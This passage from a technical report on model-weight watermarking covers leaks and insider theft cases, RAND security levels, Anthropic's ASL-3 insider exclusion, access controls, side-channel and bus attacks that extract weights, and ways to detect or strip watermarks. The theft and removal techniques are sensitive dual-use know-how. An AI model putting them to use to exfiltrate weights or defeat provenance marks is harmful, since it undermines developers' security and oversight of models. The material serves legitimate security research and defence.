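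It is also unclear how well the mark survived. Quantisation rounds the weights, which can damage a mark embedded beforehand, so EmMark adds its mark afterwards. Mensch did not say whether Mistral marked the model before or after quantising it. Other people soon changed the model further. VentureBeat quotes Maxime Labonne, a machine-learning scientist at JP Morgan, who pointed readers to an "unquantized" version within days and expected fine-tuned versions to follow. Converting the file back to a larger format makes further training easier, though it cannot restore the precision lost in rounding. Only someone with Mistral's key could check whether those later copies still contain the mark.

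Mensch's statement also told everyone who had downloaded the model that it carried a watermark. They already had the weights, so they were now in the position of the adversary Pagnotta and colleagues describe, who suspects a watermark and tries the standard ways of removing it. They could also compare the model with the public Llama 2, but this probably would not have isolated the watermark, because retraining changes the weights too.

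Mistral made little visible use of the watermark. Mensch commented on the Hugging Face page that the poster "might consider attribution", and The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* found no sign that the company planned to have the files removed. Mistral did not need the watermark to prove ownership, because Mensch had acknowledged the model and nobody disputed it. A removal request would have had limited effect, since copies were already circulating.

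### Leaks, thefts and unreported cases

The International AI Safety Report, an expert review, stated that no theft of model weights had been confirmed as of December 2025. But RAND reported in 2024 that a leading model had leaked irretrievably at least once, and perhaps twice, citing Miqu and the March 2023 leak of a Meta language model.

The two statements are compatible if theft means taking weights that one had no permission to hold. Mistral gave the model to its customer voluntarily, and the customer's employee then passed it on. A count of break-ins would leave out a leak like this by an authorised user. The distinction hardly matters for the watermark, because anyone who downloads the file has white-box access whether it was stolen or leaked.

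The absence of confirmed thefts is weak evidence that none has happened. RAND warns that only some attacks become publicly known, and that most sophisticated, persistent intrusions last for years before anyone discovers them. Several of the national security experts it interviewed said that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. A watermark also would not expose a thief who runs the model privately.

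### Insiders who went after other secrets

The best-known insider cases at American AI companies concern documents, trade secrets and conversations. On 29 January 2026, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. According to the US Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, Ding took more than two thousand pages of confidential material between about May 2022 and April 2023. The department lists trade secrets about Google's custom chips and network cards, and about the software that joins thousands of chips into a supercomputer for training and running large models, but it does not list any model weights.

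In August 2026 a judge overturned part of the conviction, acquitting Ding of espionage but upholding the conviction for theft of trade secrets, as Reuters reported in *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The theft, which the judge called "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", was not enough to prove that Ding had intentionally colluded with the Chinese government, according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) reports a sentence of one year less a day, with nearly $190,000 in restitution. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

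The judge's description should worry a company that relies on keeping its marking method secret. If a feeble effort can yield two thousand pages over most of a year, a better-organised employee could presumably learn how the company marks its models.

xAI, the company that makes the Grok models, sued a former researcher, Xuechen Li, in August 2025. Bloomberg Government's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025) sets out the company's allegations. xAI had hired Li in February 2024 as one of its first 20 or so engineers. It alleges that Li copied trade secrets to personal devices on 25 July 2025 and resigned three days later, having accepted a job at OpenAI. xAI says that it discovered this on 11 August during a routine review of security logs, and that Li then admitted the theft in a handwritten note. The complaint does not name OpenAI as a defendant or allege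 that Li ever worked there. Bloomberg Government's account refers to trade secrets about Grok but does not mention weights.

According to xAI, 17 days passed between the copying and its discovery. That is fast compared with Ding's case, in which prosecutors brought the first indictment in March 2024, nearly two years after the thefts began. Even so, 17 days would be plenty of time to pass a model to someone else.

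OpenAI found an audio recorder hidden in a conference room at its San Francisco offices on 30 September 2026, and the authorities arrested an engineer, Abdulrahman Alfozan, on 9 October. He is charged with using or trying to use a device to intercept oral communications. Officials described an effort to capture sensitive discussions of the company's technology, but the criminal complaint does not explain what Alfozan might have wanted to do with any recordings. ABC News, in *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026), quotes OpenAI as saying it had "no indications" that the engineer had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data.

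On 24 November a judge agreed to release Alfozan on a $1 million bond. The judge said "there is no spy story that we are talking about right now", according to AFP's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026). The defence says prosecutors have admitted finding no new evidence that Alfozan was stealing trade secrets. Prosecutors reply that the defence is wrong to presume the investigation is complete, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026).

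A recording of a meeting can reveal how a company watermarks its models, but it can't capture the weights. The same goes for most of what Ding took. These cases support the assumption that an adversary may know the scheme, but they add little evidence that insiders obtain weights. An adversary who wanted both might need two sources, such as an engineer at the developer who discloses the scheme and a customer who fails to secure its copy of the model.

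### RAND's five security levels

In *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND tries to give developers and governments a common way to describe how well a company protects its models. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts, including two specialists in insider threats, and listed 38 kinds of attack in nine categories. They then sorted attackers into five levels of operational capacity:

1. amateurs
2. professional hackers looking for easy opportunities
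3. cybercrime syndicates and insiders
4. standard operations by leading state-level hacking organisations
5. top-priority operations by the most capable of those organisations

Each security level, from SL1 to SL5, is the protection a company needs against the class of attacker with the same number. SL1 is roughly the security an average technology company already has. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* describes SL5 as security that could plausibly defeat states whose expertise is years ahead of anything public.

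RAND's experts scored how feasible each attack is for each class of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high), to decide which security level each defence belongs in. A defence first appears at the lowest level where the matching attacker scores above 1. For example, if an attack scored 1, 1, 2, 4 and 5 across the five classes, the defence against it would first appear in security level 3 (SL3). The scores are rough averages of opinion, and the experts disagreed widely about attacks that rely on people, such as bribery, extortion or placing a candidate in a job. But they agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk and that companies should put significant effort into reducing it.

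Insiders are hard to place on RAND's scale, for much the same reason that Boenisch's ranking of attackers has problems. RAND defines each class to include all the capacities of the classes below it, but an employee with no hacking skills may have permission to load weights that a skilled criminal gang can't reach. RAND acknowledges that the third class is especially mixed, ranging from hackers to terrorists and disgruntled employees, and scores it by whichever member is best at a given attack. A company that reaches SL3 should in principle withstand disgruntled employees. That protection covers only systems the company controls, and a customer held the file that became Miqu.

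### Anthropic's exclusion of insiders

Several developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI, publish policies that tie a model's safeguards to its capabilities. Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, models that passed certain thresholds had to meet the ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) Security Standard. The standard was meant to provide a high degree of protection against most attackers, including criminal hackers, terrorist organisations, corporate espionage teams and the developer's own employees.

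On 14 May 2025, in version 2.2 of the policy, Anthropic amended a footnote to exclude "sophisticated insiders" from the standard's scope. Until then, it had expressly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders whom a state had compromised.

The policy classified insiders by access, although the word "sophisticated" misleadingly suggests skill. A basic insider had no access to the systems that process model weights. A sophisticated insider had permanent access or could request it for a limited time. The standard therefore covered employees who would have to break in to get the weights, and excluded those who could reach them in the course of their work. People in the excluded group are the most likely to take a watermarked model.

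Critics objected that attackers often get in by taking over an employee's account, so a company cannot promise strong protection against organised crime while making an exception for the accounts with the most access.

The critics also asked who counted as an insider. Anthropic runs its models in data centres owned by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and its standard covered corporate espionage teams. The critics thought that a team at one of those companies, with an executive's backing and free physical access to the machines, could extract the weights without much difficulty. Anthropic would then be failing to meet its own standard unless "insider" included the host's employees, and the critics thought few readers would take the word that way.

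Anthropic staff replied that the May amendment had excluded this scenario from the standard, and that the company applied ASL-3 protections in cloud environments as it did everywhere else. They took "insider" to mean anyone with authorised access, including people at partner companies, and said that most of these people were Anthropic employees. One staff member doubted that a cloud company's executives would approve such a theft.

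The company's definition referred to access to *systems that process weights*, but the staff member defending it meant people with authorised access to the *weights themselves*. A data-centre technician, for example, may work on the machines every day without any authority over the models on them. The staff member could not explain why the policy used the broader phrase and promised to press for clarification in the next version.

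The two sides also disagreed about how much physical access would help an attacker. Amazon designed its Nitro servers so that even its most privileged staff cannot read a customer's data, and the security firm NCC Group found no gaps that would undermine that claim. The critics replied that people with unlimited access to hardware have a long history of breaking its security. They also cited Anthropic's own paper on what a data centre would need to keep a running model confidential, and argued that most data centres did not yet meet those requirements.

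The critics' reading of the text seems more natural, but their scenario was less likely than Miqu's. One enthusiastic employee leaked Miqu, while the critics' scenario required a large company to risk criminal charges and the loss of a major customer.

Anthropic comprehensively revised the policy in February 2026 with version 3.0, which introduced published safety roadmaps and risk reports. Version 3.3 took effect on 26 May 2026. Anthropic does not mention insiders in its summaries of the 2026 versions.

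### Controls on access to weights

A company can have controls against attackers whom its security standard excludes. In October 2024, well before the amendment, Anthropic published a non-binding description of its planned ASL-3 controls. Many of them apply to the people whom Anthropic later excluded, and the company said that many of the planned controls were already in place.

The main control on weights is multi-party authorisation, which means that nobody can open them alone. Under Anthropic's plan, nobody would have permanent, highly privileged access. An employee who needed the weights would have to give a reason, confirm the request with a hardware security device and get a colleague's approval for temporary access no broader than the task required. Code review would also be mandatory, so no engineer could single-handedly change the software that handles the model.

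A simple calculation shows why a second person helps. Suppose that 100 employees can reach the weights, and that each has a 0.1 per cent chance of deciding to leak them in a given year, independently of the others. If any one of them can act alone, the chance of a leak that year is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5 per cent.

If a leak needs two willing people, the chance that the group contains at least two is

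1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ − 100 × 0.001 × 0.999⁹⁹ ≈ 0.5 per cent.

Requiring a second person cuts the risk by a factor of about 20 in this example. The real benefit is probably smaller, because one dishonest employee may recruit another, and an honest colleague may approve a request without looking closely. Giving fewer people access also reduces the risk. With 20 employees and without the second-person requirement, it would be about 2 per cent.

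Anthropic planned several other measures that would make misuse harder or easier to notice:

- tools that let researchers work with a model without direct access to its weights
- separate compartments for different kinds of sensitive material, with permissions set for each role
- manual and automated monitoring of who opens the weights
- decoys, including fake model weights, that alert the security team when someone touches them
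- regular sweeps of offices for surveillance devices

A company can let its infrastructure staff handle the marked weights while keeping the details of the watermarking scheme, especially the key, in a separate compartment that they cannot access. An insider who takes the model then knows much less about its mark. This separation is harder to maintain in a small company, where the same engineer may train the model, mark it and run the servers.

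The sweeps seemed justified two years later, when OpenAI found the recorder in its conference room. DiMolfetta and Croxton (2026) report in *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* that the case led researchers to call for tighter controls on employees' access to sensitive information.

Approval rules and monitoring work only on systems that the owner runs. Once a customer has the file, the customer decides who may open it and whether to log access. The owner can write security requirements into the contract and mark each customer's copy differently so that a leak may be traceable, but the customer's staff can still copy the file.

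Hardware can extend the owner's control to other people's machines. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and specialists from industry, government and research which security projects mattered most. The experts ranked confidential computing fourth in importance and a tamper-resistant hardware module built specifically to hold model weights eighth. Confidential computing uses processors that protect data while a program is using it, so that even the machine's operator should not be able to read it. The experts also wanted better vetting of people with access to sensitive AI capabilities.

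Either kind of hardware would let a cloud host or an early-access customer run a model without being able to read its weights, so both would have black-box rather than white-box access. But the protection would depend on the security of the device, which its holder could examine for as long as they liked. The industry also has yet to design and build the module, and many customers want a model that runs on equipment they already own.

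## How side channels leak model weights

A device can leak its model's weights even if the owner lets nobody open the model file. Every calculation takes time, uses power and gives off electromagnetic radiation, and all three vary slightly with the numbers in the calculation. Someone who measures them closely enough can work out some of those numbers. Unlike an insider, who has permission to handle the weights, a side-channel attacker may have permission only to use the device that runs them.

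*Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi, 2025), a survey of these attacks, distinguishes physical from remote access. In a physical attack, the adversary has the device, such as a drone or smart camera they bought, and can put a probe on it. In a remote attack, the adversary runs a program on the same machine as the victim's program, often a shared cloud server, and watches for delays as the two compete for memory or processor time.

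### Correlation power analysis

The main method of extracting weights, correlation power analysis, comes from cryptography, where attackers use it to steal secret keys from devices such as smart cards. Despite its name, it also works with electromagnetic radiation. The attacker gives the device many different inputs and records its power use or radiation each time. Each recording is called a trace.

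A network multiplies each input by a weight and adds the product to a running total:

zᵢ₊₁ = wᵢxᵢ + zᵢ, starting from z₀ = 0.

Here xᵢ is the input, wᵢ is the secret weight and zᵢ is the total so far. To find w₀, the attacker tries every plausible value. For each one, they calculate the totals it would have produced with the recorded inputs, and use those totals to predict the chip's power use. They keep the value whose predictions correlate best with the traces. Knowing w₀ gives them z₁ for every input, so they can find w₁ the same way.

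The search is manageable because the attacker can guess one weight at a time. Ten weights with 256 possible values each take 2,560 guesses this way, compared with about 10²⁴ if the attacker guessed all ten together.

The attacker also needs a rule for predicting power use from data. Brosch, Probst and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of Parallelism in Vector-Multiplication Units on Correlation Power Analysis*, describe the two usual ones. The Hamming-weight model assumes that power use rises with the number of 1s in a binary number. The Hamming-distance model assumes that it rises with the number of digits that change when a new number replaces an old one:

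Hamming weight: L = HW(zᵢ₊₁)

Hamming distance: L = HW(zᵢ ⊕ zᵢ₊₁)

HW counts the 1s in a binary number, and ⊕ puts a 1 wherever the digits of two numbers differ. Suppose a total changes from 5 (0101 in binary) to 8 (1000). The new number contains one 1, so its Hamming weight is 1, but three digits have changed, so the Hamming distance is 3.

As a toy example, suppose the first weight is 3 and the attacker has narrowed it down to 3, 4 or 5. The attacker measures the device's power use with four inputs. The table gives the number of 1s in each predicted total and the power readings in arbitrary units.

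| Input | Prediction if w₀ = 3 | Prediction if w₀ = 4 | Prediction if w₀ = 5 | Power reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 21 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 19 |
| 5 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 41 |
| 7 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 30 |
| **Correlation with readings** | **0.996** | **0.37** | **−0.08** | |

The right weight stands out after four measurements because the noise is low and there are only three candidates. A weight of 6 would have matched just as well as 3, since doubling a binary number shifts its digits one place to the left without changing the number of 1s.

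Real chips do many calculations at once, and the power used by the others obscures the signal from the one the attacker wants. In simulations by Brosch and colleagues, the signal from a single multiplier almost vanished once more than 16 were working in parallel. Roughly, if n multipliers contribute equally and independently to the total power, the correlation for the right weight falls to 1/√n, even if the measurement is perfect. The correlation is then 0.25 for 16 multipliers and about 0.03 for 1,024, and the number of traces required grows roughly in proportion to n. Attackers can recover some of the signal by placing a small probe close to the part of the chip they want to measure.

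### Architecture, working copy or exact weights

A successful attack may yield only the network's architecture, a working copy of the network, or its exact weights. The architecture is the easiest to get because different types of layer produce different patterns of activity. Maia, Xiao and colleagues, in *Can One Hear the Shape of a Neural Network?* (2022), read it from a graphics processor's power cable with a $3 sensor. *DeepSniffer* infers it from clues such as how much data the processor reads from and writes to memory. Neither result threatens a watermark in the weights, since a thief who has only the architecture must still train the network, and the new weights won't carry the mark.

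Most thieves need only a working copy, which performs about as well as the original even though many of its weights may be slightly wrong. Unlike a cryptographic key, which is useless with one wrong digit, a network can tolerate many small errors. An exact copy matches the original in every bit, including those that carry a watermark.

### From microcontrollers to graphics processors

In *CSI Neural Network* (2018), published at a security conference the following year as *CSI NN* (2019), Batina, Bhasin and colleagues applied correlation analysis to small networks on two microcontrollers, the simple processors found in household devices. They opened the chip's package and measured its electromagnetic radiation with a probe. They assumed that the attacker knew the inputs but not the architecture. They could see individual neurons in the traces and identify each neuron's non-linear function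 by how long it took to run. On the slower chip, one common function took about 6 microseconds and another about 189.

Batina and colleagues recovered weights to roughly two decimal places. One attempt that at first looked like a failure returned 0.890625 for a weight of 0.89. They do not say how many weights they recovered in total, but the networks were tiny. One of the largest had three hidden layers with 6, 5 and 5 neurons.

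In *BarraCUDA*, Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues (2023) extended the method to graphics processors, which run most large networks. They attacked two of Nvidia's Jetson boards, small computers for products such as robots and cameras. On the Jetson Nano they recovered 9,564 parameters, stored as 16-bit numbers, from two layers of an image classifier. On the newer Jetson Orin Nano they recovered 316 parameters from one layer, whose weights were 8-bit whole numbers.

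The attacker in this study had several advantages. They knew the architecture and had an identical device on which to learn where and when each weight leaked. They also removed the board's heatsink to reach the best place for the probe. Collecting traces from the Jetson Nano took ten days, and some parameters required up to 20 million traces. The analysis took about six minutes per weight, and the target network has several million weights. At that rate, each million would take more than 11 years on one machine, although an attacker could divide the work among many.

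The Orin Nano was harder to attack beyond the first layer because its processor adds four products at a time. The attacker must guess four 8-bit weights together, from 2³² (about 4.3 billion) combinations instead of 256. The attacker can avoid this by choosing inputs that make three of the four products zero, but that is difficult in deeper layers, whose inputs come from earlier layers.

Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026), in *Kraken*, attacked the Tensor Cores of the same board, which are circuits designed to multiply whole blocks of numbers at once. Modern networks rely on them heavily. The researchers turned some of this parallelism to their advantage. A Tensor Core multiplies the same weight by 16 different inputs at the same moment, so they predicted the combined power use of all 16 results:

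P = HD₁ + HD₂ + … + HD₁₆

Each term is the Hamming distance for one result. This approach recovered all 288 first-layer weights of a small image network. A typical weight took a few hundred thousand traces or fewer, whereas *BarraCUDA* had needed millions. The attacker still had to choose inputs that isolated one weight at a time.

*Kraken* also reports the first experiment in extracting a language model's weights from a distance. The researchers placed an antenna a metre from a consumer graphics card, behind glass, while the card ran Llama 3.2 1B, a small open model from Meta. They targeted one weight in each of three matrices and assumed the attacker already knew the seven weights before each one. After two million traces, the right value ranked first among 5,106 candidates in one matrix, fifth in another and twelfth in the third. The card's radiation clearly depends on the weights, but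 the researchers say exploiting it is not yet practical.

An attacker who prepares more can need fewer measurements of the target. In *Guess My Weight*, Fillo, Mikulec and colleagues (2026) recorded 50,000 traces on a microcontroller whose weights they knew and used them to build a statistical profile of its leakage. They then needed 171 further traces to recover one 32-bit weight exactly with a 99 per cent success rate. They used the same physical board for both steps, so the result does not show how well a profile works on another device.

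| Study | Hardware | Recovered | What the attacker already had |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batina and colleagues | Two microcontrollers | Small networks, to about 0.01; no total given | The inputs |
| *BarraCUDA* | Jetson Nano | 9,564 16-bit parameters, two layers | Architecture, inputs and an identical device |
| *BarraCUDA* | Jetson Orin Nano | 316 8-bit parameters, one layer | The same, plus control of the inputs |
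| *Kraken*, close range | Orin Nano Tensor Cores | 288 8-bit weights, one layer | Architecture and control of the inputs |
| *Kraken*, one metre | RTX 4090 graphics card | One weight ranked first, two close | Architecture, inputs and the seven preceding weights |
| Fillo and colleagues | Microcontroller | One exact 32-bit weight | Architecture, control of the inputs and a profile of the same board |

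The hardware in these experiments has become much more realistic since 2018, but the number of weights recovered has not grown since *BarraCUDA*. None of the attacks on graphics processors recovered a complete working network. A data-centre processor would be even harder to attack, since Horvath and colleagues expect that a large model could require several probes recording different parts of the chip at once.

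### Why whole networks are hard to extract

Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues (2026), in *ML Models Are Not Ciphers*, tested whether attackers simply need better equipment and more time. They simulated an attacker who sees the exact Hamming weight or Hamming distance at every step, with no measurement noise. The attacker also knows the architecture and the inputs, but has to recover the layers in order and cannot undo earlier mistakes.

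They compared three trained image classifiers with AES, a standard cipher. The table shows how many noise-free traces the attacker needed to recover the full AES key and to make a copy of each network that was as accurate as the original.

| Target | Layers | Size of the secret | Traces needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AES | 1 (first round) | 16 bytes | Fewer than 10 |
| Small image network | 8 | About 550,000 weights | 5,000 |
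| VGG-11 | 11 | About 9.7 million weights | 20,000 |
| ResNet-18 | 21 | About 11 million weights | 200,000 were not enough |

Depth appears to matter more than size. VGG-11 and ResNet-18 have almost the same number of weights, but ResNet-18 has nearly twice as many layers. The attack on ResNet-18 failed after about 2,400 hours of graphics-processor time, worth more than $5,000. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 96 layers, each containing several matrices of weights.

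These figures are for working copies. Even with 150,000 traces, the attacker did not recover every weight of the eight-layer network exactly. Qaiss and colleagues attribute the difficulty to two differences between networks and ciphers.

**Rounding.** Networks usually store numbers in a floating-point format, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits, so the gaps between representable numbers widen as the numbers grow. In the 16-bit format used in the study, neighbouring numbers are about 0.001 apart just above 1 and about 0.008 apart just above 8. If the running total is 8, adding 0.001 or 0.003 leaves it at 8. Two different weights can therefore produce the same total, and the attacker cannot tell them apart.

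Qaiss and colleagues call this a collision and measured how often it happened between the correct weight and its closest neighbour. For the first weight in a sum, multiplication alone caused a collision for about a quarter of inputs. The rate was about half for the second weight and approached 100 per cent towards the end of long sums. Collisions affected the Hamming-distance model less than the Hamming-weight model, which needed 20,000 traces instead of 5,000 to produce an accurate copy of the small network.

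Correlation analysis depends on intermediate values that vary from one input to the next. A cipher scrambles data so thoroughly that its intermediate values look random, but a classifier gradually discards whatever doesn't help it decide on a class, so the values in its later layers vary less. In the extreme case, an input to a later layer is zero for every picture the attacker tries. The weight attached to that input never affects the total, so no number of traces can reveal it.

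This also affects how to read the earlier experiments, because *BarraCUDA* used networks with random weights and attackers have often used random inputs. In the simulations, random weights made the numbers in later layers either grow too large for the format or shrink towards zero, and extraction failed completely from the fourth or fifth layer. A trained network leaked more, especially when the attacker used real pictures. Image networks apply the same weights to every part of a picture, so Qaiss and colleagues also improved their results by choosing, for each weight, the part where its inputs varied most.

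The copies worked well because small errors tend to disappear during the calculation. Rounding removes many of them, and so does the non-linear step after many layers, which turns every negative number into zero whether or not the attacker has calculated it correctly. But in the last layer, the attack sometimes recovered all the weights for a class with the wrong sign, so the copy consistently got that class wrong. The attacker could find and reverse this mistake with a few labelled pictures.

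When Qaiss and colleagues added a little noise, the attack on the small network needed about 100 times as many traces. They then estimated a realistic noise level by reproducing the conditions of *BarraCUDA*. Even with 12.24 million traces from a trained version of the same type of network, the attacker exactly recovered only 34 per cent of the 864 weights in the first layer and 5 of the 288 in the second.

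The noise estimate comes from a single measurement set-up, and *Kraken* has since shown that a better leakage model can considerably reduce the number of traces needed. The study also leaves open whether networks that use whole numbers, which avoid floating-point rounding, are easier to extract. The noise-free results are stronger evidence, because no probe can do better than a perfect measurement. An attacker would need a better method of analysis to extract a large modern model this way.

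Device makers can make extraction harder still. Batina and colleagues suggest shuffling the order of the multiplications within each layer, so that the attacker cannot tell when a given weight is in use. They also suggest masking, which combines the data with fresh random numbers so that the leakage no longer depends on the weights. Both slow the network down. Metal shielding is simpler and would block attacks from a distance, according to *Kraken*, but it protects less against someone who can take the device apart.

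### Reading the weights in transit

Reading the weights as the machine moves them is much easier than reconstructing them from the arithmetic. A computer with a separate graphics processor sends it data over an internal connection called the PCIe bus. In *Hermes Attack*, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2020) used this unencrypted traffic to rebuild complete models on three Nvidia graphics processors, and the copies were as accurate as the originals.

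The attacker needs physical possession of the machine, which a customer running a licensed model normally has. *Hermes Attack*, a talk abstract on InfoconDB, describes a buyer who wants to avoid paying the licence fee in future years. The seller may encrypt the disk, control how the machine starts up and restrict administrator access, but none of this protects data on the bus. A vendor could therefore still lose a model that it delivered to an early-access customer in a form the customer's staff cannot open.

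*DeepSteal* (2021) targets weights in the computer's memory. According to the paper, most earlier hardware attacks had revealed only high-level information such as the architecture. It describes the Hermes attack as an open channel rather than a true side channel, because the attacker reads unencrypted data, and adds that encrypting the traffic would prevent the attack.

Confidential computing can provide that encryption if it covers the connection to the graphics processor as well as the main memory. But the processor normally has to decrypt the weights before multiplying by them, so its power use and radiation may still depend on them. An observer may also be able to see which memory addresses the processor uses, and when. Mohammadi and colleagues cite an attack on custom chips that used such access patterns to work out the architecture and parameters of encrypted models.

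### Where the watermark key is

Someone who extracts marked weights gets the mark along with them, but usually not the key. In Uchida and colleagues' scheme, the device running the finished network does not use the secret matrix, so measuring the device cannot reveal the matrix directly. The same is true of EmMark's random seed and TATTOOED's secret codes. A trigger set is also absent from the device, although the weights contain the network's trained responses to it.

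GaussMark is a less clear case because its key is noise added to the weights on the device. An adversary who recovered the weights would still need the clean checkpoint to isolate the key, and recovery errors larger than the added noise would hide it.

Some text watermarks do need the key on the device. The software uses it at every step to decide which words to favour, so the key must stay in memory while the model is writing. The key may be a much easier target than the weights. If the software uses AES for this, for example, the attacker has to recover only 16 bytes, and the simulated attack on AES took fewer than ten noise-free traces. An attack using real measurements would need more. Methods of protecting short cryptographic keys are also well established, and masking one small calculation adds far less overhead than masking a whole network.

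The key is also present on any computer that checks for the mark. Batina and colleagues showed on a microcontroller that an attacker who knows a network's weights can recover an unknown input from a single side-channel trace. A thief who has the marked weights could in principle use this method to recover the trigger inputs while a judge's computer tests them. The attack would be much harder on a graphics processor, but the risk is still a reason to run the check on a machine that outsiders cannot reach.

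### Would a mark survive in an approximate copy?

A thief who reads the exact weights from the bus also copies the whole mark and still has to remove it, but an approximate copy might lose the mark by accident. None of the power-analysis experiments above used a watermarked network, so they don't directly show whether this happens. Qaiss and colleagues recorded the kinds of error in their copies, which allows some predictions.

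Rounding errors should barely affect a watermark like Uchida and colleagues', which stores each bit as the sign of a weighted sum. Neighbouring 16-bit numbers normally differ by no more than about 0.1 per cent. If every weight in the marked layer were wrong by that amount, and the errors were unrelated to the key, each sum would typically change by no more than about 0.1 per cent of its usual size in an unmarked network. Hardly any sums would change sign, because embedding the watermark pushes them away from zero.

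Weights that never affect the traces are a greater danger to this kind of mark. When several candidates fit equally well, the program in the study picks the largest, which for a completely inactive weight would be close to 5. Typical weights are much smaller, and all those in the first layer of Llama 3.2 1B are below 1. A few values near 5 could therefore overwhelm the sums that carry the message, even though the copy would still classify ordinary pictures correctly. The problem was most visible in the second-to-last layer of VGG-11, where each weight has only one input. A mark is safer in layers that apply their weights across the whole picture, and a thief who replaced unknown weights with zero would damage the mark less.

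EmMark changes selected integer weights by one unit, so an error of one unit in those weights can erase a bit of the watermark. But *BarraCUDA* and *Kraken* both recovered 8-bit weights exactly, on processors that added up the products without rounding. An attacker who extracted a complete integer model might well copy the watermark too.

The survival of trigger sets in a copy is the hardest to predict, though some indirect evidence suggests they would survive. Qaiss and colleagues used their copies to design adversarial examples, which are pictures with small changes that make a network misclassify them. Pictures designed with copies made from 5,000 traces fooled the original network about as often as pictures designed with its exact weights. The copies therefore matched the original's behaviour on some unusual inputs as well as ordinary ones. However, a trigger image may activate parts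 of the network that ordinary pictures leave at zero. The attacker cannot recover the weights for those parts from ordinary pictures, so the copy might respond wrongly to the trigger.

A thief who can extract only the early layers can still save effort by keeping them and training new later layers. In the simulations, this substantially reduced the number of labelled pictures needed to approach the original's accuracy. The new layers would contain no weight-based mark, and they would not learn the trigger responses unless the thief happened to train them on the trigger set. A trigger mark would therefore survive only to the extent that the early layers produced it. An owner who expects such theft has a reason to put a weight-based mark in the first few layers, which side channels also reveal most accurately.

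Researchers could test these predictions fairly easily, because Qaiss and colleagues have published their code and their attack on the eight-layer network needs only 5,000 simulated traces. They could watermark that network with several schemes, extract a copy of each version and run the owner's check on each copy.

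## What an adversary can do with the weights alone

A thief who has only the weights may not know whether they carry a watermark, or which scheme produced it. They can look for signs of one, or skip the search and change the model in a way that damages many kinds of watermark at once.

### Finding a mark

The random key in Uchida and colleagues' scheme does not completely hide the mark. In *RIGA*, Wang and Kerschbaum (2021) cite their earlier finding that the mark changes the distribution of weights in the marked layer enough to be visible in a plot.

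The change comes from L_mark, the part of the loss that writes the message. It keeps falling as each keyed sum moves further from zero, so training keeps pushing the weights in directions set by the key. Longer messages need larger pushes. Suppose the owner writes T bits into M weights with a random key, and every sum has to move the same distance. The typical change per weight is then roughly proportional to

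√(T / (M(M − T))).

Embedding a 256-bit message in 576 weights requires changes nearly four times as large as embedding a 32-bit one. Li and colleagues cite work showing that Adam, a popular training algorithm, also dramatically distorts the histogram of marked weights. This is probably because Adam tends to move every weight by a similar amount at each step, however small its gradient.

An adversary can also train a small network to tell watermarked weights from unmarked ones. Wang and Kerschbaum tried this on Uchida and colleagues' scheme, on DeepSigns (which stores its message in a network's average activations) and on their own scheme before they added any concealment. The detector was right more than 90 per cent of the time on all three, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

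Their scheme, RIGA, hides the mark by training against such a detector. The detector learns to separate the marked network's weights from those of unmarked networks, and its success counts against the marked network:

L = L_task + 0.01 L_mark + 0.1 L_detect

L_detect is small when the detector classifies the marked weights as ordinary. Training alternates between the two networks until the weights both carry the message and look ordinary. With the watermark concealed this way, detection accuracy rarely rose above 60 per cent.

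The test was hard because Wang and Kerschbaum assumed an adversary who knew the training data, the architecture and the marked layer. An adversary who did not know the scheme would struggle to produce the marked examples needed to train a detector. But one who examined a different feature of the weights might do better than the detector the owner trained against. The concealment is also expensive. Wang and Kerschbaum trained 500 unmarked networks for each of their three tasks to provide examples of ordinary weights, and no developer could afford to do that for a large language model.

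The location of a mark can expose it even if its numbers look ordinary. The last layer of a language model gives every token in the vocabulary a score, and some designs then add an output bias, which is one fixed number per token. An owner could put a mark in the bias by using a secret key to choose a small amount to add to each score. But most recent language models have no output bias, so a thief who compared the file with similar models would see an extra list of numbers. Setting the list to zero would erase the mark and, if the owner had added it to a finished model, restore the clean model exactly.

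### Fine-tuning, pruning and distillation

A thief who finds no watermark can still try to remove any that might be there. They can fine-tune the model without the watermark's loss term, which may let the weights drift away from the message. They can also prune the model, which sets some of the weights to zero, or distill it by training a different model to imitate its answers.

Marks in the weights usually survive fine-tuning and pruning. *DICTION* (2022), which proposes its own scheme, describes the earlier one by Uchida and colleagues as robust to both, though not to detection. Fine-tuning starts from weights that already do the task well, so it tends to move them only a little, and each bit of the message depends on hundreds of weights. Wang and Kerschbaum tested RIGA more harshly by doubling the size of the training steps every ten passes through the data. The larger steps eventually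 ruined the network, but the message showed no noticeable damage while the network still worked.

In the broadest test of generic removal, from 2021, Lukas and colleagues watermarked image classifiers with eleven schemes and applied 29 attacks. The attacks altered the images before classification, modified the stolen weights, or trained a new model on the stolen model's outputs. No scheme was robust to every attack, though on ImageNet no single attack removed every watermark.

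Blurring, compressing or otherwise altering the pictures often lowered the share of matching bits but seldom removed a mark. Modifying the weights was fast, but it was unreliable unless the attacker designed the change for a particular scheme. Uchida and colleagues' mark survived every modification except one designed for schemes of its type.

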